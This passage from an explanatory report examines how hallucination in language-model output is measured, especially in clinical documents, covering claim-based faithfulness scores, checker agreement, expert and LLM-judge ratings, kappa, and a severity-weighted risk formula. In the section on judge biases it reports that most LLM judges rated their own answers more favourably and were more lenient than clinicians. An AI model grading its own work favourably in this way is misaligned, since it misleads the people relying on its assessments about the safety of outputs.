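*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) adapted the formula to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model along with the user's question. In response to one prompt, an LLM breaks the answer into statements. In response to a second, it judges whether the passages support each statement, giving a yes or no and a brief explanation. The "faithfulness" score is the share of statements that receive a yes.

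On questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, this score agreed with human annotators 95 per cent of the time. The test was easy because the score only had to pick the more faithful of two answers, one that ChatGPT had written with access to the page and one that it had written without. Detecting one wrong dose in an otherwise faithful answer is much harder.

Claim-based checks seem to be the most common design in new work. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore, and *ragR* (2026) brings the Ragas metrics to the programming language R. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) still explains faithfulness with the same fraction. *Deepchecks* (2026) describes a commercial product that mixes designs by using a small language model to extract factual statements and then calculating an entailment score for each.

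Trained classifiers are also used. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) names MiniCheck, which checks claims against a document, and LettuceDetect, which labels individual tokens. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) lists QAGS and SummaC among the sources of "widely used metrics", but question-based checks such as QAGS may be becoming less common. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) picked five checkers from a public leaderboard for a detailed test, and all five judged claims directly.

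Buyers are most likely to see the results of such checks as a single percentage. The company Vectara, for example, publishes hallucination rates for summarisation. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that the rates on Vectara's leaderboard of 22 October 2026 ranged from 6.5 to 19.2 per cent for the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models.

### One claim in twenty

Suppose a discharge summary makes 20 claims and the record supports 19 of them. The score is 0.95 whichever claim is the unsupported one.

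| Discharge summary | Supported claims | All claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong middle name | 19 | 20 | 0.95 |
| One invented drug dose | 19 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Everything supported, but the penicillin allergy is missing | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Everything supported, plus a true drug warning that isn't in the record | 20 | 21 | 0.95 |

The summary with the best score could kill the patient. The last row might be a warning not to take ibuprofen with warfarin, which is sound advice because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. That warning lowers the score as much as the invented dose does.

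Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the method: that all facts carry equal weight, that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* repeats all three. They are reasonable for biographies checked against Wikipedia, the use Min and colleagues chose them for, but a wrong dose matters more than a wrong birthplace, and equal weighting counts them the same.

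This problem is worse in longer summaries. If the summary with the invented dose had 20 more claims, all trivial and supported, its score would rise to 0.975, but the dose would still be wrong.

Developers can't easily train a checker to account for severity using labels that leave it out. Polytope, one of the six datasets that Laban and colleagues combined for their benchmark, included a severity level for each error, but they reduced its labels to "consistent" and "inconsistent" to match the other datasets.

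### Omissions

An output that omits the allergy scores 1.00 because the formula counts only claims that appear in the output. QAGS has the same limitation because its questions come from the summary. Wang and colleagues note that the QAGS score is highest when the summary contains any subset of the information in the source.

Min and colleagues give an example of a text with high precision and a gap that is obvious to a human reader. A model's biography of Mary I of England describes how her father's annulled marriage removed her from the line of succession, and it ends with her humiliation at being declared illegitimate. It omits how she returned to the succession and became queen.

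A model can therefore do well by writing less. In the automatic evaluation by Min and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter versions of two early open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both scored around 40 per cent, but Alpaca's biographies contained 17 facts on average and Vicuna's 46. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the number of facts, and how often the model declines to answer, next to the score. These figures would show when a model writes very little, but they wouldn't help with the discharge summary, where a single claim is missing.

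Ragas has a separate "answer relevance" score, which Es and colleagues intended to penalise incomplete answers. An LLM writes questions that the answer would suit, and the program measures how similar they are to the real question. A discharge summary that omits the patient's allergy would still suit a request to summarise the admission, so the omission would probably not lower its score.

Reversing the direction of the check can, in principle, catch omissions. Laban and colleagues describe an earlier metric that draws its questions from the source document, so that missing information lowers the score, and another, QuestEval, that draws them from both texts. But a good summary leaves out most of its source, so checking for omissions requires a judgement about which details are important, such as the patient's allergy, and which are not, such as their parking permit. The section on scores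 that weigh harm covers later research measuring the harm that omissions do.

### The wrong source

A consistency check passes any error that the output copies from its source, such as a wrong dose in a referral letter or outdated advice in a guideline. In law, a brief can accurately quote a real case that a later court has overruled.

Sources can also contradict themselves. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page whose table listed one award for a film producer's directing debut, while its text listed several and cited an article that didn't support this. PerplexityAI repeated the claim from the text. Human checkers marked it as unsupported, but a program that retrieved only the text would have passed it. If a medical record contains both an old and a new medication list, whether a dose passes the check could likewise depend on which list the program retrieves.

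In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), replacing documents retrieved by search with evidence chosen by human annotators raised the accuracy of LLM fact-checkers by 14 to 22 percentage points. The models stayed the same, so a low score may reflect a bad search rather than a bad answer.

Factual-consistency checks can also make the reverse error and flag a true statement because the source lacks it. Laban and colleagues call a summary with such an addition "accurate but inconsistent" and count it as an error, citing the finding by Maynez and colleagues that most additions were wrong. If a newer model adds correct warnings, counting them as errors could lead developers to make a less useful product.

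### Splitting and verifying

A language model writes the claims, and the score depends on how many it writes. If one program divides a discharge summary into 10 claims and another divides it into 40, the same false dose lowers the score by 0.10 in the first case and 0.025 in the second. Splitting can also change the meaning. "Take warfarin once the clinic has confirmed your blood test" might become "Take warfarin" and "The clinic will confirm your blood test", so the condition that protected the patient is lost before the claims are checked.

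Checking a whole text at once is worse than splitting it. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) tested HHEM, a classifier that gives a whole summary one score, on summaries in which the hallucination was often a small part of a long text. HHEM was right 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding a method that verifies the text in segments raised accuracy to 61.7 per cent but increased the running time from ten minutes to over eight hours.

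Verifiers also make mistakes. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) classified the errors of a one-billion-parameter verifier. The verifier accepted claims because they shared words with the document, failed to combine facts from several sentences, and confused negations and times. It also rejected claims that were mostly supported, and sometimes justified a verdict with reasons that weren't in the document. Confusing negations or times is particularly worrying in medicine, where "took warfarin until May" and "has taken warfarin since May" call for opposite decisions before surgery.

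A verifier can be wrong about many claims and still produce an accurate total, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. The abstract of *FActScore* reports an error rate below 2 per cent for the automatic version, but this is the gap between its overall score and the human one, not the share of wrong verdicts. It also depends on using the best variant for each model. The variant that came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Using ChatGPT as the verifier gave better verdicts on individual facts, but most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported ones, so it overestimated the scores of the weaker models. Errors that cancel out are acceptable when ranking models, but a patient can still be harmed if the verifier accepts a single false dose.

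### Two denominators for the same notes

*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that writes nursing notes at a hospital in Taiwan. A nurse dictates, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording, GPT-4o arranges the text into a structured note, and the nurse reviews the note before uploading it. To measure hallucination in 327 cases, the researchers used a claim-based metric from Ragas to compare each generated note with a human transcript of the recording.

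| Text given to GPT-4o | Unsupported content, average per note | Notes with at least one hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Human transcript | 2.35% | 28 (8.56%) |
| Speech recogniser adapted to nursing | 2.51% | 26 (7.95%) |
| Unadapted speech recogniser | 8.98% | 65 (about 20%) |

The same notes have a hallucination rate of 2.35 per cent by content and 8.56 per cent by note. The choice of denominator also changes the order of the first two rows, since human transcripts do better by content and the adapted recogniser does better by note. These differences are well within the margin of error, so neither order means much, but a vendor could pick whichever looked better. The abstract gives only the 2.51 per cent figure.

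Dividing one column by the other shows that, in the notes from human transcripts that contained any hallucination, about 27 per cent of the content was unsupported on average. The errors were therefore concentrated in a few notes. If they had been scattered at random at the same rate through notes of 20 claims each, about 38 per cent of the notes would have contained at least one. Calculating the share of notes that contain a hallucination from the share of content that is unsupported therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

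The rate per note is more useful to a ward than the rate per claim, because nurses review whole notes. Staff uploaded 65,417 notes through the system in August 2025. At a rate of 7.95 per cent, about 5,200 of the drafts would have contained something the nurse hadn't said. The study doesn't report how many of these the nurses corrected.

It is unclear whether the paper reports a share of claims, as its methods section says, or a share of tokens, as a note under the results table says. Su and colleagues also present the check as ensuring that the model didn't omit clinical facts, but they ran the metric in its precision mode, which can't detect omissions. GPT-4o both wrote the notes and judged them. The researchers acknowledge that they had no formal review by nurses to compare the results with, and they say such a review should include medication doses.

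### How far the checkers agree

Kulkarni and colleagues tested six types of metric across 37 models and four datasets. Two of them, Q² and the consistency evaluator from UniEval (a suite of trained evaluation models), were factual-consistency checks. Agreement with human labels averaged 0.68 for Q² and 0.50 for UniEval. Both figures are areas under a precision-recall curve, which don't depend on a threshold. GPT-4 as a judge averaged 0.74, but that figure is a weighted F1 and so isn't directly comparable. An appendix gives F1 for all three, and on that measure Q² scores only 0.57, against 0.54 for UniEval and 0.74 for the judge.

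UniEval labelled nearly everything in two subsets a hallucination, which was enough for an F1 of 0.75 on one of them. Critic, an entailment classifier, scored up to 0.83 on one collection of dialogues but only 0.49, worse than guessing, on dialogues from another source.

The 37 models matter less to these results than a reader might expect from their number. The texts with human labels came from older systems such as GPT-2 and T5, and from ChatGPT. The judge that the paper calls GPT-4 was GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

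Godbole and Jia tested stronger checkers, including GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained for the purpose. On 14 sets of claims with human labels, the two had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 76.2 and 77.4 per cent. But they often flagged different claims, so the choice between them would matter a great deal to a hospital. On five of the sets, fewer than half of the flagged claims were flagged by both. On a set of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo passed 68 per cent of the supported claims and caught 53 per cent of the unsupported ones, while the figures for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B were roughly the reverse.

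The checkers also misjudged how often a system hallucinates. On one set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo understated the room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, while another checker with the same balanced accuracy overstated it by 11.2. The errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points for whole summaries, which count as faithful only if every claim is faithful.

Word overlap explained many of the checkers' mistakes. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims whose wording was close to the source, and they tended to reject supported claims worded very differently. People adopted these tools to get away from ROUGE, but the tools show a weaker form of the same problem seen with "Start warfarin" and its safe paraphrase. Splitting the source into chunks caused further false alarms when a claim drew on distant passages.

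A sample of human labels can make a checker's estimates of hallucination rates more accurate. Godbole and Jia used labelled claims from one system to choose the threshold at which Bespoke-MiniCheck flags a claim, then estimated the hallucination rates of five other systems. On one set of questions, the average error in these estimates fell from 14.4 points to 3.4. The threshold has to be chosen to reduce that error, because choosing it for the best balanced accuracy raised the error to 20.2 points.

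Tests from 2026 show some progress, but results are still uneven. *GauntletScore* reports 79.5 per cent for its own checker on the full test set of the benchmark that Godbole and Jia used, matching the best published result. Godbole and Jia's figure of 77.4 per cent came from the validation set, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest a large improvement.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on four benchmarks. All had an F1 above 0.8 on HaluEval, whose hallucinations ChatGPT was prompted to write, and one reached 0.996. On naturally occurring errors from RAG systems, none reached 0.7. F1 was also 0.09 to 0.23 lower for sources of more than 5,000 characters than for short ones, and a hospital record can easily exceed that length.

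*RAGognizer* (2026) shows that checkers' results transfer poorly between datasets. LettuceDetect had an AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.92 on questions from RAGTruth, the dataset its developers trained it on, but 0.61 on another benchmark. MiniCheck-7B scored lower on RAGTruth (0.63) than on a different set (0.83). A buyer learns little from a checker's best published score unless the test documents resemble the buyer's own.

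All of these studies assume that the human labels are correct. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* warns against this assumption, and some of the checkers' apparent mistakes may be annotation errors.

### What a trusted source makes possible

With a good source, consistency checks are still much better than overlap scores. On 235 summaries of news articles, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements of correctness, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-2 and 0.30 for the best overlap score. On a second set, whose summaries reworded the articles more heavily, the correlation was only 0.17 for QAGS and 0.13 for the best overlap score.

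These checks can catch some errors that barely affect overlap scores. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that a baseball player had been named Pitcher of the Year when Wikipedia had Pitcher of the Week. That one word makes the claim false, and a claim-based check gives it no credit if the verifier works correctly. Similarly, an NLI model should label "Start warfarin" a contradiction if the instruction in the record is to stop it, and "Discontinue warfarin" as entailed.

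The checks are also reasonably good at comparing systems. In the study by Godbole and Jia, GPT-4 Turbo got 26 per cent of the pairs of systems wrong and Bespoke-MiniCheck got 20 per cent wrong, but their only errors were finding a significant difference where there was none or missing a real one. When human labels showed that one system was clearly better, no checker ranked the worse one first.

The individual results may be more useful than the score. A claim-based check lists the claims it couldn't match to the source, and QAGS shows which questions got different answers. A pharmacist who sees that the unmatched claims are a middle name and a dose of warfarin can tell within seconds that the dose needs attention first.

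## Accuracy as rated by people and by LLM judges

An accuracy rating, unlike an overlap score or a consistency check, can draw on whatever the rater knows. A doctor reading a discharge summary can notice that the penicillin allergy is missing, and can recognise a warning about ibuprofen as sound even though the record doesn't contain it. But the rating also depends on the question the rater answers, the material the rater can see, and how researchers combine the results.

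### How ratings are made

| Format | What the rater decides | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Binary verdict | Whether the output is correct | How bad an incorrect output is |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | How good the output is | Which error lowered the grade |
| Pairwise preference | Which of two outputs is better | Whether either one is safe |
| Error count | How many errors there are | What each error could do |

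In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians rated five language models' answers to exam-style medical questions as "correct" or "incorrect", and could abstain if they lacked the expertise. "Incorrect" covered factual errors, missing information, answers too vague to judge and potentially unsafe statements, so the label does not distinguish a vague answer from an unsafe one.

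These physicians had a reference answer, but other raters work from the source. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), junior doctors listened to recorded phone calls and rated summaries of them. They had no transcript, so they had to find a detail in the recording to check it. A hurried rater is also more likely to miss a wrong dose in a long text. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) limited each conversation that clinicians rated to 20 turns or 4,000 words, to keep the time per rating similar.

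Researchers then pool the ratings. Philipp and colleagues took the majority verdict. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* averaged the scores of two experts and gave the hallucination rate as the share of cases with at least one hallucinated item. Pooling can also discard the severity that raters recorded. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* had separate categories for major and minor safety concerns but reported them as one group.

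Majority votes and averages treat disagreement between raters as noise, which is risky if an error is easy to miss. If two raters overlook a tenfold overdose and a third notices it, the majority verdict is "correct". On a five-point scale, their grades might be 5, 5 and 1, and the average of 3.7 would suggest a decent answer with a few flaws.

### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who mark most answers "correct" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

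κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose two doctors rate 100 answers:

| | Doctor B: correct | Doctor B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: correct | 80 | 2 | 82 |
| Doctor A: incorrect | 2 | 16 | 18 |
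| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

They agree on 96 answers, so pₒ is 0.96. By chance, both would say "correct" 0.82 × 0.82 of the time and "incorrect" 0.18 × 0.18 of the time, so pₑ is about 0.705. Kappa is therefore 0.255 ÷ 0.295, or 0.86, which is very good agreement.

Suppose the doctors also judge which of the 16 answers they both marked incorrect could harm a patient. Each picks eight, but only four are the same. They also agree that four others are harmless, so they agree on half of the 16 answers. Chance would produce the same level of agreement, so kappa for harm is 0. Kappa for correctness is still 0.86 because it doesn't depend on the doctors' judgments of harm.

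Raters can agree closely on which responses contain hallucinations. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, kappa was 0.906, and the raters initially disagreed on only 81 of 1,876 responses. But kappa would be just as high if they disagreed completely about which hallucinations were dangerous, because it was calculated only on whether a response contained one.

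The same people can also agree much more on one kind of rating than on another. Philipp and colleagues had all ten physicians rate 200 questions. Their average kappa for correctness was 0.61, but their agreement on whether the questions were easy, medium or hard was only 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two raters. Like harm, difficulty is a matter of degree, and judging it depends on clinical experience.

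Kappa falls when errors are rare, even if raw agreement stays the same. If the two doctors had both marked 95 answers correct and one incorrect, and had disagreed on four as before, they would still agree on 96 per cent, but kappa would be only 0.31. The low kappa is informative because the answers that matter for a good system with few errors are those that either doctor marked incorrect, and the doctors would agree on just one of those five.

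### Six radiologists counting errors

Error counts are more detailed than verdicts, and researchers often use them to validate metrics for radiology reports. For the ReXVal dataset, six radiologists compared each of 50 original reports with four generated ones. They counted errors in six categories: false findings, omissions, wrong locations, wrong severity, and two kinds of mistake in comparisons with earlier scans. They also classified each error as clinically significant or insignificant.

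*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely the radiologists' error counts agreed by averaging the correlations between pairs of radiologists for each error category and each of four groups of reports. The averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors and from −0.06 to 0.32 for insignificant ones. In some categories of insignificant errors, therefore, one radiologist's count did not help predict another's.

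Developers usually validate a new metric by correlating its scores with the six radiologists' pooled error counts. Li and colleagues conclude that a high correlation isn't enough to show that the metric is clinically reliable, because the radiologists disagree on the number and significance of the errors.

Averaging across the six radiologists improves reliability somewhat. If their disagreements are independent, the reliability of the six-person average is 6r ÷ (1 + 5r), where r is the average correlation between two radiologists. The 24 average correlations for significant errors have a mean of about 0.35, which gives a reliability of 0.76. But for the category with an r of 0.12, reliability is only 0.45. Even a metric that perfectly captured what the radiologists had in common would then have a correlation of about 0.67 (the square root of 0.45) with their average, so a higher correlation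 would be hard to interpret.

Total error counts may also be more reliable than these figures suggest. If one radiologist classifies a mistake as a false finding and another classifies it as a wrong location, they disagree in two categories but agree on the total.

Even if the counts were perfectly reliable, a significant error that delays a follow-up scan would count the same as one that leads a surgeon to operate on the wrong lung. The radiologists gave no reasons for calling an error significant, so a developer can't use the data to tell these errors apart. A metric that closely matches the counts predicts how many errors radiologists would report, but not how much harm those errors would do.

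### Heart-attack transfers

Many American hospitals can't perform the emergency procedure that reopens a blocked heart artery, so they have to transfer patients who need it. The doctor who accepts a patient by phone may not be the one who treats the patient on arrival. Wrenn and colleagues used speech recognition and GPT-4o to summarise 31 such calls to a Nashville hospital. Seven junior doctors rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and two doctors rated each summary.

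The average rating was 4.6, and the lowest averages, for thoroughness and freedom from hallucination, were 4.4. But the two raters gave the same grade only 62 per cent of the time. Their average weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.19. Three-quarters of the grades were 5s, which lowers kappa as described above, so 0.19 may somewhat understate how well the raters agreed.

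The raters' comments are more informative than the averages. The study defined a hallucination as information that a rater couldn't verify in the call, so it tested faithfulness to the call rather than factuality. One summary stated that a patient had hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure. People on the call had mentioned cirrhosis and an altered mental state, but not that diagnosis. The raters marked such inferences as hallucinations even when clinically reasonable.

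Several times, the referring doctor said a drug was being considered or was ready to give, but the summary recorded it as given. A doctor who trusted that summary might withhold a drug the patient still needed. The same "hallucination free" grade therefore covered both a correct diagnosis that nobody had said aloud and a false record of treatment. Wrenn and colleagues suggest rating valid inferences and fabrications separately.

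In *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, reviewers sorted 1,190 phrases from rehabilitation notes, labelling 9.0 per cent as hallucinations and another 19.7 per cent as deductions. Under the transfer study's definition, the hallucination rate for the same notes could have been as high as 28.7 per cent.

Raters in the transfer study also described more omissions, such as missing laboratory results and examination findings, than inaccuracies. One doctor was among the two raters for all five summaries with especially large disagreements. This doctor gave the lower average grade on four of them, often because of missing information that the doctor thought could change the patient's treatment. Wrenn and colleagues suggest that the other raters may have been lenient because they all knew the study's hypothesis and that an LLM had written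 the summaries. Averaging the two grades makes the stricter doctor's concern about treatment look like a small deduction from the score.

### LLM judges

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use LLM judges instead. The judge's prompt usually contains the question, the output to grade, and a reference answer or rubric. The judge returns a label or a number, sometimes with an explanation. Researchers validate the judge by comparing a sample of its ratings with human ratings.

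Philipp and colleagues prompted nine models to act as expert medical evaluators, using the same criteria and labels as the physicians. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus, about the same as the average kappa of 0.71 between each physician and the consensus of the other nine. The weakest judge, a small open model, had a kappa of 0.33.

Reviews of healthcare studies report similar variation. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 134 studies. Among those that reported agreement with experts, agreement ranged from 66 to 96 per cent and kappa from 0.59 to 0.88. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as information extraction, but 0.64 to 0.79 for summaries and reports, where hallucinations and omissions are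 harder to find.

The human standard used to test an LLM judge can affect its score as much as the choice of judge. In one study covered by the 2026 review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83 per cent of the time but with the majority of experts only 51 per cent, and a developer could truthfully report either figure.

LLM judges may also do worse on safety than on correctness. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared a jury of LLMs with expert panels on 300 hospital cases. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.44 for the diagnosis and 0.33 for safety. Still, the jury agreed with the original panels more closely than a second group of human experts did, although that group rescored only 30 cases.

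Evidence from law is thinner. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) used LLM judges to assess whether extracted passages were enough to explain the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The LLM judges' agreement with a legal expert was at best fair (a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4), and with only 30 documents, even that is uncertain. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) reports kappas among human experts of 0.34 for the parties' satisfaction, 0.53 for consensus and 0.61 for litigation risk. Agreement between LLM judges and the experts followed much the same pattern, so a judge's low kappa may partly reflect a question that people also answer inconsistently.

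### Biases in LLM judges

The 2026 review lists several known biases in LLM judges. A judge may prefer the first of two answers, a longer answer, fluent but weak reasoning, or the output of a related model. Researchers can reduce the first two biases by randomising the order of the answers and controlling their length. Using judges from several companies may help with the bias towards related models.

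Philipp and colleagues tested for favouritism by comparing each judge's verdicts on its own answers with those of models from other families. Four of the five judges rated their own answers more favourably than the other models did, by 8 to 16 percentage points, and the fifth rated its own 4 points less favourably. Differences in answer quality can't explain these gaps, since the verdicts being compared were on the same answers, but general leniency might, because a judge that passes almost everything will also pass more of its own answers.

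For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models respond. The same models then judged whether each response acknowledged the missing information or expressed suitable uncertainty. GPT-5.5 approved 86 per cent of its own responses, while the other three models approved an average of 70 per cent. After adjusting for GPT-5.5's general leniency, the gap fell from 16 percentage points to about 11 and was no longer statistically clear for that model alone. But GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models when it was the only judge, and third when its own vote was excluded.

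The comparison with clinicians is more worrying for safety. On a sample of 50 responses, the judges approved between 66 and 84 per cent, while two independent clinicians approved 52 and 70 per cent. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. Of the 31 responses that all four judges approved, the stricter clinician rejected eight and the other rejected five.

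Requiring all four judges to agree did reduce the errors. On its own, GPT-5.5 approved 17 responses that the stricter clinician rejected, while the four judges together approved eight. However, the sample is small, and the study's only author, Afrasyab, works for a company. Afrasyab also found that 14 of the 33 shortened prompts were still answerable. The study measures overconfidence rather than hallucination itself, though both can lead a patient to act on unsupported advice.

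LLM judges also seem to abstain less often than doctors. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, the median physician abstained on 2.7 per cent of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7 per cent of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges with the highest kappas, abstained on none of the 19,000 answers. A hospital that relied on either model's abstentions to decide which answers a doctor should check would have flagged none of them.

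### A missing cancer drug

Bleomycin is a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs sensitive to oxygen for years. Anaesthetists routinely give patients extra oxygen, which can cause severe and sometimes fatal lung damage in someone who has had the drug. The line mentioning bleomycin may be deep in an old medical record.

Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, use this danger to examine a scoring system that was designed with safety in mind. An LLM acting as an anaesthetist writes a summary of a patient's surgical risks, and other LLMs acting as specialists write their own. An LLM judge scores how well the anaesthetist's summary agrees with each specialist's:

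- coverage of the specialist's listed risks: 30 per cent
- critical items: 30 per cent
- correctness and specificity: 20 per cent
- order of priorities: 10 per cent
- recommended actions: 10 per cent

The critical items come from a list of safety rules. If the anaesthetist's summary misses a major item, that part of the score can't exceed 0.40, the total can't exceed 69 out of 100, and a person has to review the case. A total of 90 or more counts as high agreement.

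Suppose a specialist should list ten risks, including earlier treatment with bleomycin, and the anaesthetist's summary covers the other nine perfectly. If all the remaining parts get full marks, the total depends on what happened to bleomycin:

| Bleomycin in the specialist's summary? | Is it on the list of critical items? | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 79, reduced to 69, with human review |
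| Yes | No | 97 |
| No | Yes or no | 100 |

In the most dangerous case, both summaries omit the same fact, so they agree and get a perfect score. The cap doesn't apply because the judge has no evidence that anything is missing. Clegg and colleagues propose sending low-agreement cases to a person, but that wouldn't help here either. Two LLMs could easily miss the same line, particularly if they are versions of the same model.

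Clegg and colleagues also question the judge's scores. The judge must "penalise" inaccuracies, but its instructions don't specify by how much, and it might not treat "arterial oxygen saturation" and "SpO₂" as the same thing. They recommend calculating scores with ordinary program code wherever possible, which would make the arithmetic reliable but wouldn't detect the missing bleomycin. Their system is an illustration, and they give no statistics on how often such omissions occur.

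### When raters agree about harm

Researchers validated BLEU, ROUGE and the consistency checks against human judgement. Similar tests give some reason to trust LLM judges, for example the one in which Janiak and colleagues compared them with ROUGE. If expert ratings were worthless, there would be little reason to trust any of these measures.

Experts can also agree about harm if the rubric covers it. Bentley and colleagues simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot recognised the risk and directed the user to human help. They rated each aspect as "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". The worst behaviour determined the rating for each aspect, so good advice elsewhere couldn't compensate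 for a dangerous response.

Agreement among the clinicians (alpha = 0.77) was much higher than in the transfer study. They had trained together and used a form with 30 specific items, whereas the physicians in the study by Philipp and colleagues had no joint calibration. Still, in 63 of their 229 disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". All the raters also worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, so clinicians elsewhere might apply the rubric differently. Medical experts have also rated harm directly in other projects, including NOHARM, which the section on scores that weigh harm covers.

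Using the same rubric, four LLM judges agreed with the clinicians' consensus with alphas between 0.77 and 0.82, but they caught only 77 to 85 per cent of the 106 conversations that the consensus rated as having high potential for harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha and missed 24 of these conversations. GPT-5.2 had a lower alpha, 0.78, and missed 16. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a buyer who chose the judge with the highest overall agreement would have chosen the one that missed the largest number of high-harm conversations.

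## Why an error rate is not a risk

Better raters would remove many of the faults described so far. But even if a hospital knew exactly how many errors two systems make in discharge letters, it could buy the more dangerous one, because harm depends only partly on the number of errors.

### The formula

Risk is expected harm, so it is the sum of the harm to expect from each type of error:

risk = Σ fᵢ × uᵢ × aᵢ × sᵢ

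The symbol Σ stands for a sum over all types of error, such as wrong names, invented doses and missing allergies. For each type i:

- fᵢ is the frequency, the number of such errors per 1,000 outputs
- uᵢ is the chance that such an error goes uncaught
- aᵢ is the chance that someone acts on it if nobody has caught it
- sᵢ is the severity, the average harm if someone does act on it

Each factor applies only to the errors that got past the previous step, so multiplying them doesn't assume that they are independent.

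An error rate is the sum of the frequencies alone. Dividing the risk by the error rate gives the average harm per error, so the formula can also take this form:

risk = error rate × average harm per error

Error rates therefore rank systems correctly by risk if the systems' errors do about equal harm on average. The ordinary scores can't show whether that is true, because they estimate at most one or two of the four factors.

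| Score | What it estimates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap score | None of the factors directly, since a mismatch may be an error or a harmless rewording | All four |
| Consistency check | The frequency of claims the source doesn't support, with all types added together | Omissions, errors in the source, and u, a and s |
| Accuracy rating | The frequency of errors that raters notice, and severity if the form asks about harm | u and a |

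A hallucination detector could lower u, but its recall limits how many extra errors readers would catch because of it.

### Two systems

Suppose system A makes 20 errors per 1,000 outputs, 2 of them severe. System B makes 40 errors per 1,000 outputs, but on average only 0.4 are severe (2 per 5,000 outputs). A minor error does 1 unit of harm and a severe one does 100. For now, suppose nobody catches the errors and someone acts on every one.

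| Per 1,000 outputs | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 18 | 39.6 |
| Severe errors | 2 | 0.4 |
| Cost of minor errors | 18 | 39.6 |
| Cost of severe errors | 200 | 40 |
| Total cost | 218 | 79.6 |

System A has half as many errors but nearly three times the risk. Its average error costs 10.9, compared with 2.0 for system B.

The weight of 100 for a severe error is arbitrary, but system B is safer at any weight above 13.5. If a minor error has a weight of 1 and a severe error has a weight of w, the weighted total is 18 + 2w for system A and 39.6 + 0.4w for system B. These are equal when w is 13.5.

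Now suppose people review the outputs and miss all the minor errors, but catch 90 per cent of system A's severe errors and 20 per cent of system B's. This could happen if system A's severe errors are absurd, such as 500 mg of a drug that comes in 5 mg tablets, while system B's are plausible, such as 10 mg instead of 5 mg.

| Per 1,000 outputs, after review | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors left | 18 | 39.6 |
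| Severe errors left | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Total cost | 38 | 71.6 |

System A is now the safer choice, although neither model has changed. This holds at any severity weight because system A has fewer errors of both kinds left than system B. With system B's catch rate fixed at 20 per cent, system A is safer as long as reviewers catch more than about 73 per cent of its severe errors.

The example also shows why an overall catch rate is a poor guide. Reviewers catch only 1.8 of system A's 20 errors, or 9 per cent, but those errors account for 83 per cent of the cost. Multiplying the original cost of 218 by the 91 per cent of errors that remain would give a remaining cost of 198, when the true figure is 38. An accurate estimate multiplies catch rate by severity within each type of error before adding up the results.

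### Readers and actions

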